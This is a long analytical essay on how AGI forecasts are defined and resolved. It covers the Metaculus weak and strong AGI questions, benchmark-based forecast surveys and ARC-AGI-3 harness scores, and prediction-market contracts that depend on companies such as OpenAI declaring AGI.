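The best models may well be able to meet the Montezuma's Revenge requirement now. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. Those games wait for the player to move, however, while Montezuma's Revenge needs well-timed jumps. Because the limit is the equivalent of 100 hours of real-time play, a tester could pause the game between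 frames to give a slow model time to think. That would still be a sizable project, since 100 hours at one decision per second comes to 360,000 decisions, and one of Astra's runs on ARC-AGI-3 cost $26,000.

### The strong question's tests

The strong question's Turing test is much harder to pass. It lasts two hours, participants can send images and audio files, and the judges are told to ask difficult questions that favor humans. A single demonstration of this test, or of a "sufficiently similar" one, is enough if Metaculus's administrators think the test is well designed, which is a matter of judgement. The criteria do not set a number of judges or a pass mark, and a critic could say that the judges in nearly any Turing test were too easy to fool.

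The model car is the only physical test on either list. Given suitable robotic hardware, the system must build the car by itself from a detailed hobbyist kit. A single success would again be enough. Nobody appears to have tried it in public, perhaps because robotics companies have little reason to choose this kit over a task their customers would pay for.

The other two tests are MMLU and APPS. MMLU, short for Massive Multitask Language Understanding, is a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects from law to physics. OpenAI reported a score above 90% for its o1 model in 2024. APPS is a collection of programming problems, and the system's first answer to each problem has to pass every check for that problem. Leading models now handle much harder programming work, but their developers have moved on to newer tests, so the APPS requirement could stay formally unmet even though it is easy.

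### All four in one system

Because one system has to pass all four tests, the most difficult test sets the date, or the one that nobody gets round to running. Let *t*(*s*, *i*) be the date on which someone shows that system *s* passes test *i*. The question then resolves to

date = minₛ maxᵢ *t*(*s*, *i*)

A system's date is the day it passes the last of the tests, and the milestone's date is the earliest of these across all systems. A system that never takes one of the tests has no date.

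Mollick counts three of the four tests as met, but each by a different model: GPT-4.5 for the Turing test, GPT-3 for the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 for the SAT. That is reasonable evidence about what AI can do, but it does not show that any one system passed all three. Laboratories replace their models every few months, which adds to the problem. A newer model is probably better at everything its predecessors did, but someone has to show that or persuade the resolver to assume it.

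Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that some model will be able to pass all four of the weak question's tests by the end of 2027. If one can, she thinks there is only a 40% chance that anyone will run the missing tests on it and publish the results. Her forecast for the question is 0.90 × 0.40 = 36%. If a new model then raises the 90% to 99%, her forecast rises to only 39.6%, and further progress in AI will hardly change it because she is already nearly certain that a model could pass.

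Metaculus' medians imply that superintelligence will arrive before the system described in the strong question, which must assemble a model car and pass three other tests. The weak question's median is September 2027. Another question asks how long after weakly general AI the first superintelligence will follow, and its median in Metaculus' latest available listing is 28.1 months. Adding the two gives January 2030, about ten months before the strong question's median of November 2030. Adding medians is not strictly valid, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question. Even so, the order is difficult to explain unless forecasters expect either the robotics or the paperwork to lag behind.

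Both questions also require a "single unified software system". In the weak question, this means the system should be able to, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress while playing the game. The requirement is meant to exclude a bundle of specialist programs presented as one system. The difference was fairly clear in 2020, because the programs that played Atari games could not use language. It is less clear now, because a language model can write and run other programs. If a model trained a small game-playing program and then described what that program was doing, readers could disagree about whether this was a single system using a tool or the kind of bundle the clause was meant to exclude. The model car task raises the same problem, since a robot may use one model to plan and another to move its hands.

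Traders noticed the clause early. One participant in *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a market on the play-money betting site Manifold, bet "no" because of Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement for a unified system.

### Why the weak question's date moved later

The medians of the two questions have moved as follows:

| When forecast | Weak question | Strong question |
|---|---|---|
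| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| December 2024 | December 11, 2026 | |
| February 2025 | | April 4, 2030 |
| July 2025 | May 2, 2027 | |
| October 2025 | October 17, 2027 | June 2033 |
| February 2026 | | April 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 23, 2028 | February 2033 |
| Later in 2026 | September 3, 2027 | November 8, 2030 |

Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (March 2026) reports Mollick's remark that forecasters expected weakly general AI later than they had before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. This seems strange at first, since AI had improved enormously in between.

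Much of the recent delay comes simply from waiting. In July 2025, Metaculus showed forecasters giving a 25% chance of a date before December 28, 2025, a 50% chance of one before May 2, 2027, and a 75% chance of one before May 9, 2030. December 28 came and the question was still open, so the first 25% was no longer available. Removing it and rescaling the rest moves the median to the point where the old forecast reached

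0.25 + (0.50 × 0.75) = 0.625

The old forecast's cumulative probability passed 62.5% between May 2027 and May 2030, probably in the middle or second half of 2028. The actual median in June 2026 was June 23, 2028. If forecasters had learned nothing in the intervening year except that the question had not resolved, their median would have been about the same.

Doubt about whether anyone will run the tests explains the weak question's later date better than doubt about AI's abilities or pessimism about AI in general. Between October 2025 and June 2026, the weak question's median moved eight months later. If forecasters thought ability was the obstacle, the rapid progress they saw in AI should have pulled the date forward. General pessimism should have delayed the strong question too, but its median moved four months earlier. Someone who believes that a model could already pass, and is waiting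 for a person to test it on an Atari game, has no reason to change the date when a better model comes out.

In June 2026, Metaculus forecasts put a 25% chance on the weak question's conditions being met before November 11 of that year, and a 25% chance on their not being met until after March 2032. A spread this wide would fit an event that could happen any week if somebody made the effort, but might otherwise not happen for years.

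Metaculus also has a narrower question on the game itself, *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), which allows less than 30 minutes of learning. In November 2025 its estimate was April 29, 2026, about a year and a half before the weak question's median at the time. Only 62 people had forecast on it, and the two questions may define success differently, but those forecasters evidently did not expect the game to remain an obstacle until late 2027.

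Forecasters may also have changed their expectations of how strictly Metaculus would judge the tests. This is harder to rule out, because a strict administrator would delay the resolution date, just as a lack of testers would. But Metaculus does not seem to have ruled publicly on any of the individual tests, so forecasters had little new information about how strict its administrators would be.

Changing views of AI probably caused two of the other movements. Between February and October 2025, the strong question's median moved later by more than three years, far more than the passing of eight months would explain. After June 2026, and probably by late July, both medians moved earlier, the strong one by 27 months and the weak one by almost ten. A general rise in confidence about AI would explain both of these shifts, whereas news about an Atari test would explain only one.

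The reasons forecasters give are not much help. Metaculus lets users list "key factors" and vote on them. In February 2026 the most popular factor on the strong question was a Chinese war with Taiwan, which was marked as making general AI arrive earlier, while reliable AI agents were marked as making it arrive later. Either the labels were reversed or the voters were not entirely serious. On the weak question, 22 votes went to an AI enrolling at an art school in Vienna. None of the eight factors visible on the strong question was about whether anyone would run the tests.

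### Too easy, too hard or beside the point

Some critics suspect that many forecasters never read the criteria and answer the title alone, based on how close AGI feels. If so, the median mixes forecasts of two different events. Defenders reply that regular users of the site know to check how a question's details differ from its title. Nobody knows how many do, but the weak question's title once made that mistake easy. Its old web address, which Metaculus still used for the question in December 2024, includes the words "artificial general intelligence system". Metaculus later changed the title's wording to "weakly general", a more modest description of the same kind of test.

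The complaint that the tests are too easy applies even to the strong question. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* reflects its creator's worry that a rigid system, unable to develop new abilities for itself, might pass. The market will resolve according to whether its creator feels comfortable calling the winning system AGI. It gave a 76% chance that the question is too weak, but traders had staked too little play money for the figure to mean much. If the worry is justified, the strong question is likely to resolve in favor of a system that is not AGI.

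Other people think the tests are too hard or require the wrong abilities. A model could do years of research in mathematics and never qualify because it could not handle physical objects. One forecaster considers the Montezuma's Revenge test quite important because without it the weak question would be far from AGI. That was a sensible view in 2020, when learning a new game quickly from the screen looked like the ability that language models lacked. If the best models now have that ability, passing depends mostly on whether anyone runs the test, and the question could fail to record the milestone after it has been reached.

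The two lists may not matter much to an economist. A system could pass every test without being able to replace an office worker, because none of the tests involves dealing with colleagues or working for months on an unclear assignment. Another system could take over much of office work and still fail the Atari game. Anyone who uses the medians to plan for job losses is assuming a link between passing the tests and replacing workers that isn't part of either question.

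There is still a good case for leaving the two questions unchanged. People have forecast on the same two lists of criteria since 2020, so a median from 2022 can be compared with one from 2026. If Metaculus dropped the Atari game now, the question would resolve earlier, which would reward people who had ignored the criteria and penalize those who had read them and allowed for the delay. Other forecasts also depend on these questions. The superintelligence question counts time from weakly general AI, and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the strong question and its criteria. Metaculus can instead open a better question next to an old one without changing what existing forecasts are about.

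A new question could resolve on what a system can do, rather than on what someone has shown it doing. Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* includes a discussion of a market on the year when an AI "capable of passing" a demanding Turing test exists. That wording removes the need to run the test, but somebody then has to judge whether the AI would pass. The same discussion shows another risk of relying on a person. The creator of the original market had deleted their account, and traders were being asked whether that market should copy the other market's answer.

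### Who could bring the date forward

AI laboratories have the most influence over how the two questions resolve, because under both, a confident and credible statement by a system's developers can stand in for a demonstration. OpenAI, Anthropic or Google could run the weak question's four tests on one model, publish the results and probably settle that question within weeks. But no rule requires a company to test its model on a game from 1984, and a company that did not want headlines about general AI could leave the question open by skipping that test.

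Outsiders can run only some of the tests for the weak question. A university group with access to a public model could run WinoGrande, organize longer Turing tests and pay for the hours of Montezuma's Revenge. The group could not show that the model had seen fewer than ten SAT exams, because only the developer knows what was in the training data. Unless Metaculus disregards that condition, the developer can block a resolution by not disclosing this information. The strong question has no such condition, but it requires a robot, so only organizations with robotics laboratories could attempt it.

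A forecaster who had predicted an early date would gain by organizing the missing test, and the rules would count the result if it was credible. The test would reveal something true about AI, unlike paying Soulja Boy to delete tweets, but the date would still depend partly on when a forecaster decided to pay for it.

Metaculus's administrators decide whatever the criteria leave open. They could accept the San Diego experiment as a Loebner-type test or reject it as too short, and they could count a newer model as having passed any test that an older one passed. The date of a success is also open to argument, because the strong question resolves to the day when the system and its capabilities were first publicly described, not the day of the ruling. If someone showed in 2028 that a model released in 2026 could pass every test, the administrators would have to decide whether the launch announcement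 had described those capabilities well enough, and their decision would move the resolution date by two years.

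## Benchmark scores as the test

The Metaculus questions can stay open because nobody has to run their tests. A question writer can avoid that problem by choosing a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method) for which AI companies already publish results. "Will any model score 90% by December 31?" leaves about as little to judgment as a question on AI progress can, though someone still has to decide which published score counts.

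### The AI Digest survey

AI Digest, which publishes explainers on AI progress, worked with researchers at the AI Futures Project on a survey about 2025 that drew 421 respondents between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) say in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that they promoted it on Twitter, by mailing list and through their own networks, so respondents were mostly people who already followed AI closely. According to Epoch AI's analysis, 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half of respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030.

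Even that last figure involves two different definitions. Epoch AI uses Grace and colleagues' definition, which includes physical work, but respondents answered a question about cognitive tasks only.

The survey had eleven questions, all optional. Five asked for the best score that any AI system would reach on a benchmark by the end of 2025. The others covered OpenAI's ratings of its own models' risks, the combined revenue of three AI companies, and how many Americans would name technology as the country's main problem. The benchmark results were:

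| Benchmark | Tasks | Best score when people forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Seven open-ended machine learning problems | About 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 real software problems in Python | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 40 tasks from professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Over 350 simple jobs on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
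| FrontierMath | Several hundred very hard mathematics problems | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the performance of the starting code and a score of 1 matches that of an expert's reference solution. Two of the benchmarks have a second starting score because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. On FrontierMath, o3's score of 24% was already higher than earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025.

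The announcement also complicates the ranking of forecasters. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project came 41st out of 413, but 8th among the 138 who answered before o3, according to his organization's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

The median forecasts were nearly exact for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, somewhat high for SWE-bench Verified and 20 points low for Cybench. These results are little help in judging who is right about AGI. Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted the benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected it later, and chance could easily explain the small difference. Epoch AI points out that a person can expect scores to climb quickly and still think they are little help in predicting when machines will replace workers.

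### Which number counts

Epoch AI first gave the OSWorld outcome as 66.3% and raised it to 72.6% after publishing its analysis. The correction doubled the median forecast's error, from 6.3 points to 12.6, although Epoch AI still describes the forecast as "fairly close" in the text. The corrected score is also higher than 72.4%, the success rate of the computer science students who had tried the original tasks, so the answer to a question on whether AI would match those students in 2025 would have changed from no to yes.

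A parallel market, Manifold's *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?*, divided the possible scores into bands. It paid out on 70–80%, but traders who chose 60–70% would have won if the score had been 66.3%. A correction of six points therefore decided which traders won, while it only made survey respondents' errors somewhat larger or smaller, because each respondent had named a number.

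Those traders had already spent months arguing about which version of OSWorld the question referred to. The benchmark's maintainers had moved to a revised version, OSWorld-Verified, and stopped reporting new scores on the original. Eli Lifland, who was in charge of resolving the survey's questions, wrote that the score on the original should settle the question, "as best we can estimate". He planned to email the maintainers, and if they could not supply a score, he would use his best guess or withdraw the question.

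There was no simple way to convert scores between the original and revised versions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 26–28% on the original to nearly 36% on the revised version, while the score of OpenAI's computer-use agent fell from 36% to about 31%. Another trader later concluded from the criteria and comments that the revised version counted after all. Manifold's rule was to follow AI Digest's figure, so the traders were partly forecasting Lifland's decision.

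The survey's rules on repeated attempts also needed interpretation. For RE-Bench, Binksmith and colleagues accepted a Claude score in which the model tried each task 128 times and kept the best result, because the whole run cost less than paying a person. For SWE-bench Verified, they rejected o3's 71.7%, which took the best of five attempts, because a programmer fixing real software usually cannot see the hidden tests used to choose the best attempt. The distinction is sensible but easy to miss. Epoch AI's own table lists 71.7% as the score to beat, and some respondents used 72% as their starting point. Counting the excluded score may explain part of their overshoot.

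The RE-Bench question specified the original seven tasks, but the outcome of 1.13 comes from Gemini 3 Pro's results on five of them. If Gemini had done no better than the supplied code on the other two, its average would have been

(5 × 1.13 + 2 × 0) / 7 = 0.81

It could also have done better on those two than on the rest. Epoch AI adds that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have beaten Gemini if anyone had tested them. The median forecast of 1.1 was very close to the result, but that result could be off by several tenths.

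A missing task mattered much less on Cybench. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, graded her own answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She noted that Anthropic had rebuilt only 39 of the 40 tasks and that its model solved 32 of them. The score is 80% if the missing task counts as a failure and 82.5% if it counts as a success.

For FrontierMath, OpenAI measured the starting score, 24% for its own model o3, while Epoch AI measured the final score, 40.7%. In Epoch AI's tests, o3 had reached at most 18.7%, which makes the year's gain 22 points. A forecaster who predicted that gain and added it to OpenAI's 24% would have entered 46%, and her forecast would have counted as five points too high in the survey.

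Lifland resolved the survey's questions and chose its scoring method, and he was also one of its forecasters. He had committed to staying anonymous on the leaderboard, so a favorable ruling could not improve his public ranking. It could still have affected the rankings of his colleagues, two of whom finished 10th and 16th.

### Whether anyone would publish a score

The outcome of a benchmark question also depends on whether companies report their results. Many respondents expected companies not to report Cybench scores, since a high score would suggest that a model was good at cyberattacks and bring more scrutiny. Epoch AI thinks this is one reason the median forecast was too low. Someone who forecast 62% may have underestimated AI or may have expected a model to reach 80% without the company publishing the score.

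Binksmith and colleagues told respondents that the best Cybench result so far was 35%, unaware that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already published a score of 45% for OpenAI's o1.

A single company could prevent one question in the 2026 edition of the survey from resolving. Manifold's *What will be the best OpenAI-Proof Q&A score by Dec 31, 2026?* copies that question's terms. If nobody publishes a 2026 result, the question resolves as ambiguous. If OpenAI changes the tasks, the latest official version counts.

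Another 2026 question concerns METR, a nonprofit that estimates the length of task an AI system can complete half the time. Under the terms of Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, a new set of METR tasks replaces the old one if it is a "clear successor" of comparable difficulty. This clause will probably matter, because Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was a 24-hour horizon, and she wrote that METR would need new tasks to measure even that accurately.

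### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

A forecasting question can name the benchmark, the threshold and the date and still have two answers. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made up of unfamiliar games, is an example. It scores a model by comparing the number of actions the model needs with the number people needed. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, which are the software and settings a tester uses to run a model.

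The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the provider adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long histories so that they fit. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the provider adapter.

Other leading models show similar gaps. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports both scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, and the standard score for Claude Fable 5.2. Fable's higher score comes from ARC Prize's *Results*.

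| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness | "At least 90%?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | No / Yes |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | No / Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | No / Yes |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | No / Yes |

A forecaster who gave a 90% chance that a model would reach 90% by the end of 2026 would have a Brier score of 0.01 under the adapted harness and 0.81 under the standard one. Of these models, Fable 5.2 scores highest on the standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra on the adapted one.

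Naming an official source does not settle which score counts. ARC Prize's results page lists GPT-6's 99.95% in the same column as GPT-5.6's 7.78%, although GPT-6 used the adapter and GPT-5.6 used the standard harness. On the standard harness, GPT-6 scored 62.7%. The technology site TNW compared the 99.95% with the 7.78% in its launch coverage and later corrected the impression in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

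A careful question writer would have to specify the reasoning setting and the games as well as the harness. With the standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed, and it did better with reasoning switched off (35.2%) than on the low setting. GPT-5.6 Sol's score varied with the choice of games, from 7.8% on ARC Prize's leaderboard to 13.3% on the public games with the same harness.

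OpenAI had criticized the standard setup before Astra's release. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it explained that the harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out each game repeatedly. With reasoning retained and old material summarized, as in OpenAI's products, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argued that tests should use the settings customers use.

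ARC Prize answered that shared settings make comparisons between companies fair, The Decoder reported. It also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions. Both positions are reasonable, and which score is better depends on what the forecast is for. An employer wondering what an AI product could do next year would want the adapted score, while the standard score is more useful for comparing models on equal terms.

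A forecasting question has to specify which score counts before the results come in. That would have been hard when ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, because ARC Prize committed to reporting both scores only after testing Astra that September. A question that allowed any harness would also have counted results from harnesses built by outsiders. According to TNW, Nvidia built a harness that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level.

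Neither score settles whether Astra is AGI. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that executives at OpenAI and Nvidia spoke as if Astra were AGI, but ARC Prize had said from the start that a full score would not prove a system was AGI.

### Ten abilities in one percentage

Any single benchmark is narrow, and one response is to combine many tests. The cognitive-profile definition by Hendrycks and colleagues covers ten domains, each worth ten points: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. These totals appear to be on the same scale, which makes them tempting to use in a forecasting question.

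GPT-5's total of 57% depends on weighting the domains equally. If mathematics, where GPT-5 got full marks, counted double, its total would be (57 + 10) / 110, or 61%. If memory storage, where it scored zero, counted double, its total would be 57 / 110, or 52%. A question asking whether a model had reached 60% would resolve differently under these two weightings, even though GPT-5's abilities would be the same.

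The weights don't affect which systems reach 100%, because that requires full marks in every domain. Below 100%, a high score in one domain can make up for a low score in another. A system that was perfect in every other domain but could not store new memories would score 90%. A question with a 90% threshold could therefore resolve yes for an assistant that had to relearn its job every day, which most people would consider spurious. Using the lowest domain score instead of the total would prevent this, but GPT-5 would then have scored zero despite its progress in other domains.

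Weighting also affects predictions based on the trend. Between the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, the total rose by about one point a month. At that rate, it would reach 100% around the start of 2029. But the total cannot pass 90% unless memory storage improves, and GPT-5's rise came entirely from other domains, so the two totals can't be used to predict how fast memory storage will improve.

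RE-Bench's average score has a similar weakness. Epoch AI lists estimated maximum scores of 1.25 to 2.53 for the benchmark's seven tasks, so an exceptional result on one task can offset a poor result on another.

### Better scores without better models

Once a benchmark becomes well known, companies have a reason to train for it. Epoch AI says many laboratories optimize their models for SWE-bench Verified and that some people's job is to raise the score. Several respondents expected rapid gains for this reason, and their forecasts were too high. Targeted effort evidently does not guarantee a given score, but it does make the score a less reliable measure of ordinary programming ability.

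That link may be fairly weak. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, OpenAI now regards SWE-bench Verified as increasingly contaminated, meaning that its solutions have appeared in models' training data. The commenter also reports that METR found that the software's maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written fixes that pass the benchmark's tests. If that proportion held for the best system of 2025, which scored 80.9%, maintainers would accept its fixes for about 40% of the problems.

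The survey's rules let the resolver adjust or disqualify a score if there is evidence that contamination substantially raised it. That is fair to forecasters, but the resolver has to estimate what the model would have scored without having seen the answers, usually without access to the training data. FrontierMath is a difficult case because OpenAI commissioned it and has the questions and solutions for all but 50 problems, which were held back. This does not show that OpenAI trained on them, but forecasters cannot check whether it did.

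Benchmark designers can limit the problem by keeping tasks secret. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the foundation reports record scores only on task sets it has not made public. Sarma and colleagues recommend hidden test sets and benchmarks whose tasks change every month, partly because scores on leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years. But with monthly changes, a forecasting question written in January may be about a different test by December.

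Companies can also raise a score by choosing which run to report. TNW describes a Fortune investigation that compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for Astra and found five altered figures. One was Astra's hallucination rate, which went from 4.2% to 2% and back. The draft OpenAI sent to journalists gave 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, which matches ARC Prize's result for Astra at maximum reasoning effort. The published post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 99.9%, which matches the result at a lower effort setting.

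Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use "benchmaxxing" to mean re-running a test under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI is less critical, saying scores routinely change in the last hours before a launch while the settings are still changing. He suggests that companies explain what changed whenever they revise a published score.

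Choosing the best run can decide a question even when every run is honest. Suppose a model's true score is 88%, and repeated runs vary around it with a standard deviation of two points. The chance that a single run reaches 90% is about 16%. If the company makes ten independent runs and publishes the best one, the chance is

1 − 0.84¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

A question with a 90% threshold would then probably resolve yes for a model that usually falls short.

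Selective submission to a leaderboard works in much the same way. In 2025, critics accused Meta of publishing Llama 4 results from an internal build rather than the version it released. According to TNW, Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the company had fudged the results. A leaderboard position obtained this way reflects the performance of a model that nobody outside the company can use.

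This matters for markets on which company has the "best" model. The Kalshi contract that named no leaderboard left the operator to choose one. Naming the leaderboard removes that discretion but gives companies more influence over the result, because they decide which build to submit and when. An employee who knew the submission date could also trade on it.

The leaderboard's owner can also change the result by revising the benchmark. When OpenAI launched Astra, the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it at 61 on its Intelligence Index, level with the model it replaced and five points behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1. The next day, the firm released a new version of the index with harder tasks and more private tests. A market due to settle that week would have needed rules specifying which version counted.

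### The case for a fixed number

The best argument for benchmark questions is that they make forecasters commit to public predictions. Cotra had thought she tended to underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate AI's practical usefulness, but she could not check because she had not recorded clear predictions in earlier years. In the survey, she instead overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark and underestimated the three companies' annualized revenue, predicting about $17 billion when the result was about $30.5 billion.

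At first she thought she had gone wrong by misreading the revenue question as asking for the year's total. She could have kept that excuse if she had not recorded a number, but she realized that she must have multiplied the starting figure supplied with the survey by her expected growth rate, which would have given the same answer under either reading.

Epoch AI's analysis includes a similar admission about FrontierMath. In May 2025, its writer expected scores to end the year clearly above 50% and thought even 75% was a reasonable forecast. The result was 40.7%, and he concluded that he had read too much into o3's sudden jump and the benchmark's difficulty labels.

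Public criteria also let other people check the grading. The AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo and his colleague Thomas Larsen did worst on RE-Bench, where both had predicted faster progress than the result showed. Anyone who reads the question can see that it called for seven tasks and that the result comes from one company's model on five, so the grading may overstate how wrong the two forecasts were.

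## Contracts that turn on a company declaring AGI

A question writer can avoid defining AGI or choosing a benchmark by asking whether a company will say it has built AGI. The company then supplies the definition, and the resolver only has to check what it said. Polymarket and Kalshi both list such contracts. In September 2026, OpenAI's president came so close to making the required statement that even this check became difficult.

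### The declarations of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Greg Brockman, the company's president and co-founder, told reporters at a briefing that people looking back in a few years might date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified.

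Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* quotes an exchange from The New Stack in which Brockman was asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. He replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He meant OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, under which declaring AGI would have had financial consequences until that April.

He had been vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, which was recorded before the launch. He said there that the model that crossed most people's threshold for AGI might be the previous one, Astra or the next one. He added that OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognize as AGI, but it had not turned out that way.

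Information Age reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast. He said that declaring AGI would have no significance, although he also thought it was "sort of" here or at least close.

On September 6 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips OpenAI used to train Astra, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that OpenAI's own chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns the same day. Huang had already told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March, "We've achieved AGI". Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, used that remark to show how little agreement there is on the term. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, counts two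 declarations before September. In March Huang had defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, but his September post did not mention that test.

Astra had scored close to the maximum on ARC Prize's benchmark, but ARC Prize said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, answered Huang within hours. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the technology research firm Forrester, quotes Marcus as saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was trying to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". On September 10 the AGI Society replied that neither Huang nor Brockman had given a definition, a test or a threshold. Forrester agreed with Huang that AGI had arrived, but thought his post sounded more like marketing than measurement.

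These replies are about whether Astra is AGI. The contracts depend on whether a company announced AGI, so a "yes" could pay out even if Marcus is right on every point.

### Three sets of rules

Polymarket's contract covers only OpenAI. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026) reproduces the terms, which are met if OpenAI "or an official representative of the company announces that it has created" AGI by December 31, 2026. The main source for resolving the contract is official information from OpenAI, but "a consensus of credible reporting" also counts.

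Kalshi's contract on OpenAI pays if the company "announces that they have attained AGI" by the deadline, according to the terms in Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* OpenAI is the only source used to settle the contract. Traders can choose a deadline at the start of 2027, 2028 or 2030.

Kalshi's contract covering any company is the most carefully worded. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* gives the terms. The company must "officially" announce AGI and "explicitly state" that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed it. Talk of "AGI-like", "AGI-level", "near-AGI" or "toward AGI" systems does not count. A private company qualifies if at least two of the listed news organizations have covered its finances or profile, so a fairly obscure startup could settle the contract by announcing AGI for publicity.

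None of the three defines AGI. A company could use any of the definitions in circulation, or none, as Brockman did.

### Brockman's words against the rules

Brockman clearly counts as an official representative, since he is OpenAI's president and was speaking at the company's launch briefing. Kalshi's rule on OpenAI does not mention representatives, but OpenAI can only announce something through a person who speaks for it.

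It is harder to say whether Brockman announced anything. When directly invited to make a formal declaration, he talked about the Microsoft contract instead. The passages of OpenAI's launch material that Information Age quotes describe Astra as "a generational leap in capability", which is a much weaker claim than having reached AGI. But Brockman also ended a press event with a slogan about AGI, and an executive of his experience must have known what the headlines would be. Siegler treats the briefing as a declaration, or at least a "yes-ish" one, and thinks OpenAI was using the word for marketing.

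The rule for any company also requires an explicit statement. Brockman came closest with "I think we're there", which Constantin (2026) quotes from The Washington Post in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. "There" plainly means AGI, but at the same time he left it to readers to decide whether Astra met their own definition. His phrase "the AGI era" is no more explicit, since an era can begin without OpenAI having built anything that qualifies. That phrase isn't on Kalshi's list of excluded phrases, but it is similar to those that are.

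None of the rules mentions personal opinions. The AGI Society quotes Brockman as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." A trader who had bet on "no" would argue that Brockman was speaking for himself. A trader who had bet on "yes" could answer that, without an accepted test, every claim to have built AGI is somebody's opinion, so "yes" could never win under a rule that excluded opinions. The "no" argument is stronger, because a company can adopt an opinion as its own in a signed post or a securities filing. The word "officially" in Kalshi's longer rule presumably requires something like that.

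On a strict reading, Brockman's remarks fall short of all three rules. They come closest to meeting Polymarket's, because it also accepts a consensus of reporting, but the reporting was divided. Constantin's headline was that Brockman said AGI has arrived, while Gizmodo described OpenAI as "not quite declaring AGI". It is also unclear what the reporters would have to agree on, since they could all agree that Brockman believes OpenAI has built AGI and still disagree about whether OpenAI announced it. ClearMarket grades Polymarket's contract C for clarity, partly because its terms name more than one kind of source and don't specify which prevails if they conflict.

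Huang's statements are clearer than Brockman's but have a different defect:

| Statement | Polymarket on OpenAI | Kalshi on OpenAI | Kalshi on any company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman, September: "I think we're there" | Probably no, but arguable | Probably no | No: not official or explicit enough |
| Huang, March: "We've achieved AGI" | No: wrong company | No: wrong company | Arguable: "we" may not mean Nvidia |
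| Huang, September: "AGI has arrived" | No: he doesn't represent OpenAI | No: he doesn't represent OpenAI | No: he credits another company's model |

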